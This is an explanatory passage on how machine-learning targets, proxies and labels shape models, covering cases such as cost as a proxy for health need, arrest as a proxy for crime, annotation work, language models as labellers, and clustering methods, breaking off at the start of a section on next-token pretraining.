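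In an invented example, the police make an arrest for one offence in two in a heavily policed area and for one in four elsewhere. Two people, one from each area, have two past arrests each. The one in the heavily policed area has probably committed four offences, and the other eight. People's behaviour tends to drift back towards the average, so suppose each moves halfway towards an average of six. They then commit five and seven offences, which lead to 2.5 and 1.75 arrests. A model given the neighbourhood will predict arrests better, but it will give the higher score to the person in the heavily policed area, who will commit fewer offences.

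The general result uses the notation from earlier, with Y* for the construct (crime), Y for the proxy (arrest) and X for the features already in the model. Z is the extra feature. Let f(X) be the best prediction of Y from X alone, and f(X, Z) the best prediction from both. Then

if Cov(f(X, Z), Y* | X) ≤ 0, then E[(f(X) − Y*)²] ≤ E[(f(X, Z) − Y*)²]

The condition is that, among people who are alike on X, those with higher scores from the larger model tend to commit no more crime than the others. The smaller model is then at least as accurate about crime. When the larger model is linear in Z, a simpler test is whether Z rises with the proxy and falls with the construct, or the reverse, among people who are otherwise alike. If it does, Z should be left out. When the proxy differs from the construct only by random noise unrelated to the features, the usual advice holds and extra features do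 no harm.

A developer can calculate how Z relates to arrests but has to assume how it relates to crime. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues explored this with records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large American county. They had real data on later arrests but had to simulate later crimes. The model without location did better when they assumed that people in heavily policed areas offended less than others of the same age and arrest record. The model with location did better when they assumed that those people offended sufficiently more. Which model a court should use therefore depends on a belief about crime that arrest data can't settle.

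Their test on the released health data is more direct because it includes a measure of later health. They trained two models to predict cost, one on 150 features, including past costs and demographic details, and the other on only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected more Black patients and more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year. Both models had the wrong target, but the smaller one had less information about which patients tend to have high costs.

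### Five sources of bias in a target

Another problem with re-arrest is that a court can observe it only for people it releases. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) groups such problems under the term "target variable bias" and distinguishes five sources.

| Source | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The proxy differs systematically from the construct | Managers' reviews stand for job performance |
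| Intervention effects | The decision changes the outcome in the records | Tutoring helps a struggling student pass, so the student seems never to have been at risk |
| Selective labels | The outcome is visible after only one of the possible decisions | A court sees re-arrests only among the defendants it releases |
| Selection bias | Past decisions treated some people differently, so the outcome data over- or under-represent them | Judges denied bail to some groups more often, and models predict re-arrest less well for those groups |
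| Confounding | Something outside the data influenced both the decision and the outcome | A social worker acted on details from a phone call that never reached the model's data |

Using cost as a proxy for need is a case of outcome measurement error, which can affect any target. The other four arise only when the decision can affect the outcome, as with a loan, a treatment or a night in jail, but not with estimating the number of objects in a photograph.

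One system can have several of these problems, and solving one may leave the others. In the child welfare example from the previous section, reports are still the proxy for harm even after correcting for the effect of the agency's help, and neighbours or teachers may report some families more readily than others.

Guerdan and colleagues also reviewed 72 experiments on how people make decisions with the help of a predictive model. In 66 of them, the researchers treated the proxy as the construct, gave people and the model the same information, and assumed that decisions did not affect outcomes. This can be reasonable, as in one of the 66 that asked people to estimate the number of jellybeans in a picture, where the actual count is the right answer. It becomes a problem when someone applies the results to bail or child welfare.

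They recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment from Chouldechova and colleagues in which a developer imagines a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and asks what worries remain. The clinic at the start of this section already had such a model, and group B was still missing out.

### Accurate records of the wrong situation

A target can mislead even when it is the right outcome and every label is correct. In 1995 the computer scientist Rich Caruana worked on a team building models to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The target was death, and his model predicted it well, scoring 0.86 where guessing scores 0.5. But another program trained on the same records produced a rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so they often sent these patients straight to intensive care, and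 the treatment saved lives. A hospital that followed the rule would have given asthmatics lower priority for that care.

Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, uses the case to define *target specification bias*, which arises when a target is operationalized in a way that doesn't match what decision makers mean by it. The doctors wanted to know who would be most likely to die if everyone received the same care, but the pneumonia records showed who died under the care they actually received. The deaths were probably recorded correctly already, so more accurate records would not have helped.

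The same thing can happen with a diagnosis. Biopsies are a reliable test for skin cancer, and a model might match their results very well. But Black patients in the United States are typically diagnosed at a later stage, so biopsy records contain too few of their early cancers. Tal argues that the target should be the diagnosis a patient would have received if the process worked equally well for everyone. On this view, accuracy should be measured against that target rather than the labels.

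This overlaps with the intervention effects and selective labels that Guerdan and colleagues describe, but Tal usefully emphasizes what decision makers want. The bias depends on that aim, so nobody can find it by looking at the dataset alone. The same pneumonia records would suit a manager who wanted to forecast deaths under the hospital's existing practice.

"The same care" also needs a definition. For a decision about admission, the most useful prediction may be what would happen if the hospital sent the patient home, while a choice between two drugs requires a prediction for each. Tal allows for several such predictions. They all describe events that did not happen, so they rest on assumptions like those in the child welfare example. If nearly every asthmatic went to intensive care, the records contain little evidence of how asthmatics fare at home.

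### Several reasonable targets for one decision

The examples so far have had a target that somebody could call wrong, but often several targets are reasonable. A lender must decide how many missed payments count as a default, and an employer may value both sales and teamwork. In *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023) propose a way to measure how much such choices affect individuals.

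They start from *predictive multiplicity*, which means that models with almost the same overall performance can give different answers about the same person. When there are only k places, what matters is who ranks among the top k. For a single target, *top-k ambiguity* comes in two forms. One is the share of all the people considered whose selection could change if the developer switched to another model that performs almost as well. The other looks only at the people whom the original model selected:

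top-k ambiguity = (selected people who would lose their place under some near-equal model) ÷ k

To compare targets, they combine the predictions into one score:

score = α₁ × (prediction for target 1) + α₂ × (prediction for target 2) + …

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so using a single target is the special case where one weight is 1. *Multi-target ambiguity* is the share of all the people considered whose selection depends on the weights.

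Suppose a clinic has one place and three patients. On a common scale, Ann scores 9 for predicted cost and 4 for predicted illness, Ben scores 6 and 8, and Carl scores 3 and 5. If cost has weight w and illness has weight 1 − w, Ann's combined score is 4 + 5w and Ben's is 8 − 2w. Ann gets the place if w is above 4/7, and Ben gets it if w is below 4/7. Carl scores lower than Ben at every weight. The multi-target ambiguity, or the share of patients whose outcome depends on the weights, is therefore two thirds. Watson-Daniels and colleagues call a rejection like Carl's stable. The clinic can justify it more easily than a rejection of Ben, because no choice of weights would have given Carl the place.

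On the released health data, multi-target ambiguity was nearly 5 per cent when the targets were total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions. Single-target ambiguity reached slightly over 2 per cent for total cost and just over 1 per cent for chronic conditions. Watson-Daniels and colleagues conclude that the choice of target matters considerably more than the choice among good models for one target.

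The percentages aren't directly comparable if they were calculated with the formulas as printed. The formula cited for a single target counts only people who lose a place and divides by the number of places, while the one for several targets also counts people who gain a place and divides by everyone in the sample. The conclusion is still plausible, because predicting a different outcome is a bigger change than slightly adjusting a model of the same one.

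In the same study, with places for the top 10 per cent of patients, more than half of those selected kept their place under every set of weights. For the rest, selection depended on how someone chose to weigh cost against illness.

### Better targets, combined targets and rubrics

The simplest remedy for a biased target is to replace it with a better one, and the cost-for-need case shows how much this can help. But this works only if someone has recorded the better outcome. Hospitals had data on chronic conditions, but no court has a full record of crime. When the true outcome is expensive to measure, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting it for a small sample, which may be too small to train a model but large enough to check which features help. When nobody can measure it, they suggest simulating it under a range of assumptions, as they did for crime.

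Developers can also combine targets. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool that helps prioritize housing for homeless people adds up three predictions for the next year: inpatient mental health care, a jail booking, and four or more emergency visits. Combining targets makes the result less dependent on any one proxy, but it doesn't necessarily remove a bias that the proxies share. All three outcomes involve contact with an institution, so a person who avoids hospitals and the police might score low and still badly need a home.

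The weights given to each target are also a choice. Watson-Daniels and colleagues searched for the weights that would put the most Black patients in the top 3 per cent. They describe the result as potentially the "best of both worlds", because it also captured a reasonable share of each outcome. They arrived at 95 per cent for chronic conditions, 5 per cent for total cost and zero for avoidable cost. This is almost the same as using chronic conditions alone, so combining the targets added little in this case.

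If no better target exists, a developer can keep the biased label and restrict the features. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, using 1,112 applications to a large master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each applicant from 4 to 20. The researchers treated these scores as the truth and created a biased label by adding b points on average to men's scores and subtracting b from women's. They trained models on the biased labels and looked at each model's top-ranked 20 per cent of applicants.

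The standard approach turns each document into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that represents the text. Nobody gave the model the applicants' gender, but gender was almost perfectly predictable from the embeddings. To measure bias, the researchers made male and female versions of each application, changing names, pronouns and similar cues, and compared the predicted scores. For this kind of label bias, they derive

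bias of the model = bias with unbiased labels + 2b × (change in how male the application looks)

The last term, the difference in the estimated probability that the applicant is a man, was 0.91. With b = 1, the biased labels therefore add 2 × 1 × 0.91 = 1.82 points to the male version of an application. As b rose to 2.5, the share of women among those admitted fell almost to zero.

The formula also shows that a model can be biased even when its labels are not. With unbiased labels, the model based on embeddings favoured the female version by about 0.64 points, though the margin of error was wide. The officers' scores showed no significant gender gap once the researchers accounted for applicants' qualifications. They attribute the model's gap to the embeddings, which missed some relevant qualifications that go with gender, so the model used gender cues in their place. They suggest that the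 same may have happened with Amazon's hiring algorithm, which marked down applications containing terms like "women's".

Their remedy is a *rubric embedding*. Working with admissions staff, they drew up 396 measures of qualities such as coursework, work experience and letters of recommendation, had language models score every application on them, and used the scores as the model's features. The resulting model showed almost no bias between the male and female versions. At every level of b, the classes it admitted were the most gender-balanced and had the highest original scores. As in the arrest example, the model with less information was worse at predicting the biased label but better at predicting the original score.

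Deleting gender cues worked less well. After the researchers replaced names and pronouns, a model could still predict gender from the embeddings with a score of 0.81, where guessing gives 0.5. Averaging the predictions for the male and female versions removed the measured bias, but it penalized women, whom the original model had favoured for what seems to have been a legitimate reason.

The experiment favoured rubrics in two ways. First, the researchers injected a bias that depended on gender alone, which a rubric without gender can block. When they instead rewarded people who had studied economics, business or engineering, who were mostly men, the quality of the class fell as the reward grew, because the rubric included applicants' subjects. Second, the original scores came from the same programme's officers, whose criteria went into the rubric, so the rubric could be expected to predict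 them well. Those scores are also a proxy, and the study can't show whether the officers choose the people who will do best. Isley and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may contain bias, that a rubric takes time and expertise to build, and that they tested only one programme.

A rubric is still useful because it makes the assumptions visible. Staff can argue about whether leadership experience should count, which they can't do with a thousand unnamed numbers. But a model trained on biased labels sets the weights, and it may set them too low for experience that women are more likely to have.

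### Whether fairness costs accuracy

Some of the evidence above suggests that measuring accuracy against the wrong target can make fairness and accuracy appear to conflict. Developers often treat the two as a trade-off, in which selecting more people from a disadvantaged group means accepting worse predictions.

The clinic's two ways of choosing 500 patients show how:

| Rule | Patients from group B | Total cost of those enrolled | Total need of those enrolled |
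|---|---|---|---|
| Highest cost | 100 | 4,100 | 4,400 |
| Highest need | 250 | 3,910 | 4,600 |

The second rule is fairer but less accurate when judged by cost, since it misses 190 units of cost, but it is both fairer and more accurate when judged by need. Obermeyer and colleagues' models follow the same pattern. Their model trained on chronic conditions captured less of the cost than their model trained on total cost, but it captured more of the illness and selected more Black patients. The smaller model in Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' health test also found more sick patients and enrolled more Black patients.

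The trade-off may also be small because many models can predict the same target almost equally well. Watson-Daniels and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that one of these models will often have less disparity between groups. If so, a developer can reduce disparity without changing the target.

The claim holds in the case where cost was used as a proxy for need, but the evidence doesn't establish how often it holds elsewhere. Much of the evidence comes from a single hospital, and the studies of crime and admissions relied on simulated outcomes or deliberately added bias. Before accepting a trade-off, a developer should ask which target accuracy was measured against and whether that target means the same thing for every group.

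Even with a perfect target, fairness will conflict with accuracy if it means selecting the same proportion of every group and the groups differ in need. In the hospital data, Black patients had an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions and White patients 1.2. Equal selection rates would have made 11.9 per cent of the selected patients Black, less than the 17.7 per cent that the biased algorithm produced.

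## How examples get their labels

Once a developer has chosen a target variable, every training example needs a value for it. Some values are already recorded, such as last year's costs in a hospital's billing system. But somebody has to look at each comment to decide whether it is toxic, or at each photograph to decide whether it shows a dented car door. This work is called labelling or *annotation*.

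Hildebrandt asks separately who determines the label and who attributes it to the data. Determining a label means deciding which categories exist and what they mean, while attributing it means putting a particular comment or photograph into one of them. The managers of an online forum might decide that "toxic" means likely to drive people out of a discussion, then pay strangers to apply that rule to 50,000 comments. The strangers may do this without ever learning what their labels are for, and the managers may never read the comments.

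### Categories and instructions

The choice of categories can change how well a model appears to work. *Position: Every Ground Truth Is a Human Construction* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) describes a team that trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain and got 74 per cent accuracy. The team then sorted the same pixels into 5 broader classes, and a new model reached 92 per cent on this easier task. Which model is more useful depends on whether someone choosing a landing site needs the distinctions the team dropped.

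Categories can also hide uncertainty. A widely used dataset of mushrooms has two classes, edible and poisonous, based on a field guide. The poisonous class includes mushrooms of unknown edibility. This grouping is sensible for someone deciding what to eat, but later users of the dataset can't tell which mushrooms the experts knew to be poisonous.

Teams also differ in when they write the rules for labelling. In *Designing Ground Truth and the Social Life of Labels*, Muller and colleagues (2021) studied labelling teams that included experts in the subject and found three patterns, which Guerdan and colleagues summarize. In *principled* design, the team writes the rules before anyone labels anything. In *iterative* design, it revises them during labelling. In *improvisational* design, labelling is open-ended and the team works out what it wants as it goes. A principled team labelling comments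 would decide beforehand whether sarcasm can be toxic. An iterative team might see its first sarcastic comment in week two and amend the rules. This lets it fix problems that nobody foresaw, but the labels from week one still follow the old rule unless somebody redoes them.

Experts who label data can end up defining the labels as well as applying them. Muller and colleagues found that the meanings of labels were "malleable, changeable, and negotiable depending on who is applying them".

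### Inside two annotation firms

Paid annotators usually have much less say. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) reports on several weeks of fieldwork in 2019 at two companies that label images for clients. The Buenos Aires company employed around 200 people, mainly young people from very poor neighbourhoods, at the legal minimum of $1.70 an hour. The Sofia company used about 60 freelancers, refugees and migrants from the Middle East, and usually paid them by the picture. The study included 24 interviews, some with managers of larger annotation firms and with engineers at a company that buys labelled images.

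One client of the Sofia firm wanted labelled faces for a facial recognition model. It emailed the annotators instructions to mark each face as male or female, choose an age band and assign one of seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or Afroamerican. The list had no "other" or "unsure", and no entry that plainly fits someone from the Middle East, where most of the annotators came from. The annotators still told the researchers that the task was easy. The man running the project, whom the paper calls Ali, zoomed in on the area around a person's eyes to show how he judged age. He remembered the adult band as starting at 15, but in the instructions it started at 16. When the firm was unsure about a label, it asked the client, and the founder explained, "We usually obey everything that they say."

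At a firm in Buenos Aires, annotators had to count and classify the vehicles entering a petrol station, and the prospective client let them choose the labels. They started with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, added pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks, and wondered whether ambulances needed their own category. This is Hildebrandt's problem of counting cups, and the team solved it by trying to guess what the client would want. Doubts at the firm normally went from annotator to reviewer, then to the team leader, the quality analyst and finally the client. One reviewer recalled an earlier project on which she had been sure of her interpretation until the client rejected it, and she concluded that she had been wrong all along.

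To save time, the team gave each category of vehicle to a single annotator. The quality analyst saw that this left no way to check accuracy, but the client would not pay for cross-checking. Each vehicle had only one label, so the data could not show where annotators might have disagreed.

Miceli and colleagues argue that research on biased labels has paid too much attention to annotators' personal views and too little to the people who give them instructions. Their evidence is strong on how the firms worked but weaker on what the annotators thought. The founder of the Sofia firm proposed the interviewees, and many of them spoke limited English, so some may have called the labels obvious because that was easiest to say. Annotators also had reason to welcome strict instructions, since deadlines were short and clear rules made the work faster.

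Crowdsourcing platforms, where workers pick up small tasks online, create a similar pressure. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation from 2020 to 2025, reports that workers risk losing their pay if they depart from the expected answer, so they try to guess what the requester wants. When they agree on a label, they may only have made the same guess.

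### Ground-truthing

Developers often build the reference answers for their own project. The sociologist Florian Jaton calls this *ground-truthing*. In *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, an essay for the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, he points out that the labels for building an algorithm and for testing it come from the same set. The same labelling decisions therefore shape both the algorithm and its test.

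In *We get the algorithms of our ground truths*, Jaton (2017) followed three researchers at a European laboratory who worked on saliency detection, finding the parts of a picture that catch the eye. For years the field had no ground truth for ordinary photographs, because people notice different things. In 2007 a team led by Liu avoided this problem by using only pictures with one obvious object. The team picked 20,840 images that seemed to fit from a set of 130,099. Three people drew a rectangle around the main object in each, and the team kept an image only if the rectangles were at least 80 per cent consistent. This left about 13,000 images on which people already agreed, and other laboratories then competed to do well on them.

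Jaton's group wanted an algorithm that could handle faces and cluttered scenes, so it needed new labelled images. The researchers collected 800 photographs, 632 of them with faces. They discussed avoiding basketball pictures because labellers might recognize the players. They had 30 crowdworkers draw rectangles around whatever caught their attention, at a cost of about $950. The researchers then overlaid the rectangles, dropped the areas that too few people had marked, and spent a week tracing outlines by hand. They designed the algorithm using 250 of the images and tested it against its rivals on the rest, where it clearly outperformed them.

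A major conference rejected the paper in June 2014, largely because the group had tested the algorithm only on its own images. One researcher told Jaton that testing on the older collections made no sense because they contained hardly any faces. Jaton adds that the algorithm would have lost on them. A year later the group submitted the same algorithm and images to a smaller conference, this time presenting the ground truth as the main contribution, and won the best short paper award.

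Jaton concludes that if two algorithms are built on different ground truths, neither is better than the other. This goes a little too far, because one could crop holiday photographs with both algorithms and ask people which results they prefer, although that would require another set of human judgements. The reviewers also reasonably worried that a team that picks the test images can pick ones that suit its method. But Jaton is right that a team has to choose some reference. In *Assessing biases, relaxing moralism* (2021), he calls these choices biases in a neutral sense, because they define what an algorithm has to learn and make its performance measurable.

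### A comment that splits five people

A forum can't throw away the comments people disagree about, as Liu's team could with pictures, because those are often the ones its moderators most need help with. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) contrasts a longstanding approach that combines several people's labels to recover one true answer with a "perspectivist" approach that treats the variation between people as information.

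Suppose five people rate a comment. The three who belong to the group it mocks call it toxic, and the other two don't.

Suppose three of five annotators call a comment toxic. If the developer uses the majority vote, the label is "toxic", just as it would be if all five had agreed, so the model can't learn that the vote was close. If the developer keeps the proportion instead, the label is 0.6. Standard training methods push a model's prediction towards the average label of similar examples, so the model learns to predict about 0.6 for comments like this one.

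Majority votes change the average label. Suppose each rater independently has a 60 per cent chance of calling a certain kind of comment toxic. The majority of a panel of five will then call it toxic 68 per cent of the time, and the majority of a panel of 25 about 85 per cent of the time. A model trained on the larger panel's votes would assign such comments a higher probability of being toxic, although people's opinions were the same.

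The proportion also doesn't show whether the disagreement is between the groups or within them, because a comment that divides both groups internally could get the same label of 0.6. A model trained on separate labels for each group learns to predict that members of A object and members of B don't. The table shows what happens if the developer recruits a different panel whose members share their group's opinions.

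| Label the developer keeps | Three raters from A, two from B | One rater from A, four from B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Toxic | Not toxic |
| Proportion calling it toxic | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Separate labels by group | A: toxic; B: not toxic | A: toxic; B: not toxic |

Real panels can have this effect too. Munir and colleagues cite a system called Jury Learning, which lets a developer choose who is on the panel whose views the model predicts. Changing the panel altered 14 per cent of the model's toxicity classifications. They also describe a study of tweets from vulnerable communities in Chicago, in which student annotators saw less aggression than community members did.

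Keeping a separate label for each group takes more raters, since one person can't represent all of group A. Somebody also has to decide which groups to distinguish, and the forum must still either remove the comment or leave it up. Either choice gives one group's view more weight, as the majority vote did, but with separate labels somebody has to make that choice openly.

Some disagreement is just error, because raters get tired and misread things. Munir and colleagues object to treating disagreement as noise, but treating all of it as a point of view would also be a mistake. Hildebrandt mentions that raters can disagree with themselves as well as with each other, and measuring the first can help to interpret the second. If raters who dissented on a comment see it again a month later and give the same answer, they probably mean it. Asking raters for their reasons also helps. Munir and colleagues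 cite work on hate speech in conflict zones, where disagreement reached 71 per cent and local experts had to discuss the context to resolve it.

### Language models as labellers and judges

Developers now give much of this work to language models, which label data and also act as judges that score other models' answers. The model assigns the labels, but it is less clear who determines them, because whoever writes the prompt names the category and the model fills in whatever the prompt leaves open from what it learned in training. For example, if a forum's prompt asks only whether a comment is "toxic", nobody at the forum has decided whether sarcasm counts.

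Munir and colleagues report that small differences in prompt formatting can change moderation results. They also cite findings that automated evaluators favour the perspective of managers and decision makers over that of the people affected, and that language models underrate subtle slights against disabled people. Many projects have people check the model's labels, but people are more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to make the effort to disagree. A checker's approval is therefore weaker evidence than a label from someone who hasn't seen the model's answer.

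One way to validate such labels is to ask whether a model fits in with a panel of people. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, propose a test that works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of examples, each with at least three human labels, and pick three of the labels for each.
2. Measure how far the human labels agree, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.
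3. Replace one of the three human labels with the model's label and measure agreement again.
4. Repeat this many times with new samples.

The model passes if agreement falls by less than a set margin in at least about 95 per cent of the repetitions. By default,

margin = 0.1 × (1 − agreement among people)

With human agreement of 0.6, the margin is 0.04, so agreement on the mixed panel must stay above 0.56. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset, or 35 per cent. With the best prompting method for each pairing, they passed in 47 per cent. Success depended heavily on the task, so a model that passes on one kind of label may fail on another.

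The test measures whether a model preserves what annotators have in common, and Omar and colleagues warn that a model can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group. On the forum's comment, for example, only four of the ten possible pairs among the five raters agree, or 40 per cent. A model that labels the comment toxic agrees with three of the five raters, or 60 per cent. Replacing one person on a panel of three with this model raises average agreement between pairs from 40 to 53 per cent, even though the model's label never matches group B's. These figures leave out the correction for chance. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately within each group when the smaller group's view matters.

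*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) reports that models can predict a group's average judgement better than human annotators can, including annotators from that group. This is plausible, because one member may guess poorly about the whole group. The paper also identifies conditions in which people do better. But an accurate prediction of the average doesn't show how much the group's members differ, and checking it still requires ratings from the group.

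In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) use a small number of human labels to correct estimates based on a model's labels, and collect more human labels from the groups whose views the model predicts worst. In a simple version of such a correction, a model estimates that a group would find 30 per cent of comments offensive. Members of the group then rate a random sample, and their figure is 10 percentage points higher than the model's for the same comments, so the corrected estimate is 40 per cent. In tests on politeness and offensiveness, the paper's method improved estimates for the groups that were harder to model, compared with collecting human labels evenly across groups. This helps a researcher measure how common offensive comments are, but is less useful to a moderator because correcting the total doesn't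 show which comments the model got wrong.

### Labels that leave little room for interpretation

Many labels are much less open to dispute than toxicity. If a biopsy shows an obvious cancer, the label hardly depends on the pathologist's background or on who wrote the instructions. Similarly, one of the researchers Jaton studied called the location of a salient object a "really fuzzy decision", but thought people would rarely dispute its outline, because "you know where the tree ends".

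Högberg and colleagues argue that every ground truth is constructed, even when it comes from direct measurement. Their example is a catalogue of fresh craters on Mars. Its compilers counted a crater as fresh if they had an image of the place without the crater and a later image with it. A new crater is a physical fact, but it would not count if nobody had photographed the spot beforehand. With biopsies, a developer has to decide what to do with borderline results and whether a patient who never had a biopsy counts as healthy. In Hildebrandt's terms, attributing the label may be straightforward while determining it is not.

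All ground truths are constructed, but how much a developer should worry about a particular label depends largely on how often it would change if another competent person assigned it. Högberg and colleagues note that even radiologists disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier readings. For a clear-cut biopsy result, a developer would learn more by asking which patients are missing from the data than by hiring more pathologists. For toxic comments, the label can depend on who the raters are. Högberg and colleagues recommend building several ground truths for the same task and comparing the resulting models. This takes little work when it only means merging classes of Martian terrain, but much more when it means recruiting another panel.

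## What data stand for when there are no labels

Labels are expensive, and sometimes nobody knows in advance which categories to use, so developers can turn to unsupervised learning. The patterns it finds depend on which records people chose and how they decided the program would compare them, and other decisions can produce other patterns. The results can still seem more objective than a supervised model's because nobody specified what the program should find.

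### Four patients in two groups

*Clustering*, the most familiar kind of unsupervised learning, sorts records into groups of similar ones. In one popular method, *k-means*, the user picks the number of groups, k, and the program looks for the grouping with the smallest value of

total = sum over all records of (distance from the record to its group's average)²

Suppose a clinic has four patients, two aged 20 and two aged 60. At each age, one patient makes 2 visits a year and the other makes 12. The clinic uses two-means clustering to split them into two groups.

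If the program splits the patients by age, the average in each group is 7 visits. Each patient is 5 visits from that average, so the squared distances total 4 × 5² = 100. If it splits them by visits, the average age in each group is 40. Each patient is 20 years from that average, so the total is 4 × 20² = 1,600. The first total is smaller, so two-means splits the patients by age.

Now suppose the clinic records age in decades. In the split by visits, each patient is 2 decades from their group's average age, so the total for that split falls to 4 × 2² = 16, while the total for the split by age is still 100. Two-means now splits the same four patients by visits.

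A common remedy is to divide each feature by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread, so that units stop mattering. Here the standard deviations are 20 years and 5 visits. Both splits then have a total of 4, and the result depends on where the program starts its search. Adding a fifth patient, aged 100 with 12 visits, breaks the tie by widening the spread of ages. A gap of 40 years now counts for less, so two-means splits the five by visits. The choice of records has changed how the program compares the original four patients.

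A clinic planning vaccinations would probably want its patients split by age, while one planning its appointment book would want them split by visits. Nobody can tell from the numbers alone which of these the clinic is planning.

What a grouping means also depends on which features are used. *What are the true clusters?* (Hennig, 2015) gives the example of students' marks and social background. A researcher could group the students by science marks, humanities marks, background or everything together. Software can select features automatically, but it can't determine which grouping the researcher needs.

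The user also has to choose how to measure distance. Hennig describes a ball of points with a ring around it. Most people who see the picture want the ball and the ring to be the two groups, but k-means with two clusters doesn't find them. The points furthest apart are on opposite sides of the ring, so the ring is a poor group if its members are supposed to be similar. It would be a better group if distance were measured along chains of neighbouring points.

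K-means returns as many groups as the user requests. If the user requests two, it will divide a clinic's patients in two even when the patients' data are spread evenly, with no gaps.

### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, asked whether any method could meet three simple conditions. The method takes a table of distances between records and returns one division into groups. The conditions are:

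- *Scale invariance*: multiplying every distance by the same number does not change the groups.
- *Richness*: every possible division of the records is the result for some table of distances.
- *Consistency*: if records in the same group move closer together and records in different groups move further apart, the groups stay the same.

No method meets all three conditions. If one did, then by richness it would put everything in one group for some table of distances. By consistency, it would still do so if any of those distances shrank, because every pair of records is in the same group. We can multiply any other table by a number small enough that all its distances fall below those in the first, so the method would put everything in one group for the shrunken table too. By scale invariance, it would do the same for the table before we shrank it. The method would therefore return one group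 for every table, which contradicts richness.

The theorem shows only that these three conditions conflict, although people sometimes take it to mean that clustering is arbitrary. It also doesn't explain the result for the four patients, because two-means is scale invariant in Kleinberg's sense. His condition multiplies all distances by the same number, whereas changing years to decades shrinks only the differences in age. Two-means does fail richness, since it always returns two groups, but few users who wanted two groups would mind.

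Consistency is the most disputed condition. Suppose a method puts all of a company's staff in one group, and then the members of two teams become far more alike within each team. No distance has grown, so consistency still requires one group, although two would now be sensible. *An Axiomatic Definition of Hierarchical Clustering* reports that Kleinberg raised doubts about the condition in the original paper. *Wide Gaps and Clustering Axioms* (2023) keeps all three conditions but applies them only to data with very wide gaps between the groups, where a version of k-means can meet them.

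Another solution is to let the method return groups within groups, such as the company and its teams. *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues, 2026) adapts the three conditions to hierarchies, adds a requirement that the order of the records makes no difference, and proves that infinitely many methods meet all four. Some of these methods produce incompatible hierarchies, and no single one includes all the groups that the others find. But any finite collection of them agrees on groups that are far enough apart. Wide gaps in the data therefore limit what a reasonable method can return. Where the gaps are small, the result depends more on the user's choice of method.

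### Whether true clusters exist

Researchers often want to know whether the groups in their data are real. Hennig separates "realist" aims, such as identifying species, from "constructive" ones, such as dividing customers into segments that a sales team can handle. A segment can be useful even if no real boundary separates it from the next one.

Researchers who want to find categories that really exist have to choose their data too. A sociologist looking for social classes can use business ownership, as Marx did, or occupation, education, wealth or social contacts, and that choice largely determines which classes the program can find. A real category may also not show up in the data. If men and women answered an attitude survey in much the same way, no method could recover the two sexes from their answers.

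Hennig argues that researchers decide what kind of group to look for, but whether the data contain such groups is not up to them. They should change their ideas when the results surprise them. Hennig describes advising people who realized that small groups were useless to them only after their preferred method produced some. On this view, clustering is scientific when researchers say openly what they want from a group and why.

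A realist could reply that some groups appear whichever method is used. Agreement between several methods is good evidence that the groups are separated in the data, but weaker evidence that the separation matters, because all the methods used the same features. If a clinic records only age and visits, no method will separate patients by illness unless illness is related to age or visits.

Von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012), in *Clustering*, argue that nobody can judge a grouping without knowing its intended use. A 2018 paper with the same main title gives two contrasting uses. Someone who merges patient records from many clinics to remove duplicates must above all avoid putting two different people in one group. Someone who groups plants to predict how a fungus will spread needs nearby plants in the same group, even if a long chain of neighbours links plants that are far apart. A method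 that suits one job could be harmful in the other.

### Treatment records written for insurers

Even a well-chosen method can group data by something other than what the developer wants to study. In lecture slides titled *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architecture*, Hildebrandt (2022) describes a developer who trains a program on patients' treatment records to improve diagnosis. Doctors document treatment with codes for insurers and often choose a code that leads to payment, so the data are partly about billing rather than illness.

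A patient might complain of tiredness and back pain. If the insurer pays for back pain but not for tiredness, the doctor has a reason to record back pain. A clustering program given many such records may find a large "back pain" group that includes people whose main problem was something else. If two insurers pay for different codes, the program may also find two groups that look like different illnesses but actually reflect the insurers' payment rules. These groups could be stable and well separated, and collecting more records would only confirm them.

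The example supports Hildebrandt's view that the training data are the proxy in unsupervised learning, although, like her case-law example, it would usually need labels at some stage. The slides include no figures for how often doctors choose codes this way, which will depend on how a health system pays them. But the mechanism is plausible, and it shows why a developer should ask who wrote the records and what they gained by writing them that way.

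Her argument leaves out the measure of similarity. The clinic's four records were correct and relevant, but the result still changed when the unit for age changed. The measure is therefore also a proxy, and it stands for whatever the user means by calling two patients alike.

### Predicting the next word

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, begin their training on text that nobody has labelled. This stage is called *pretraining*. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. Its penalty depends on the token that actually came next:

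loss = −log(probability the model gave to that token)

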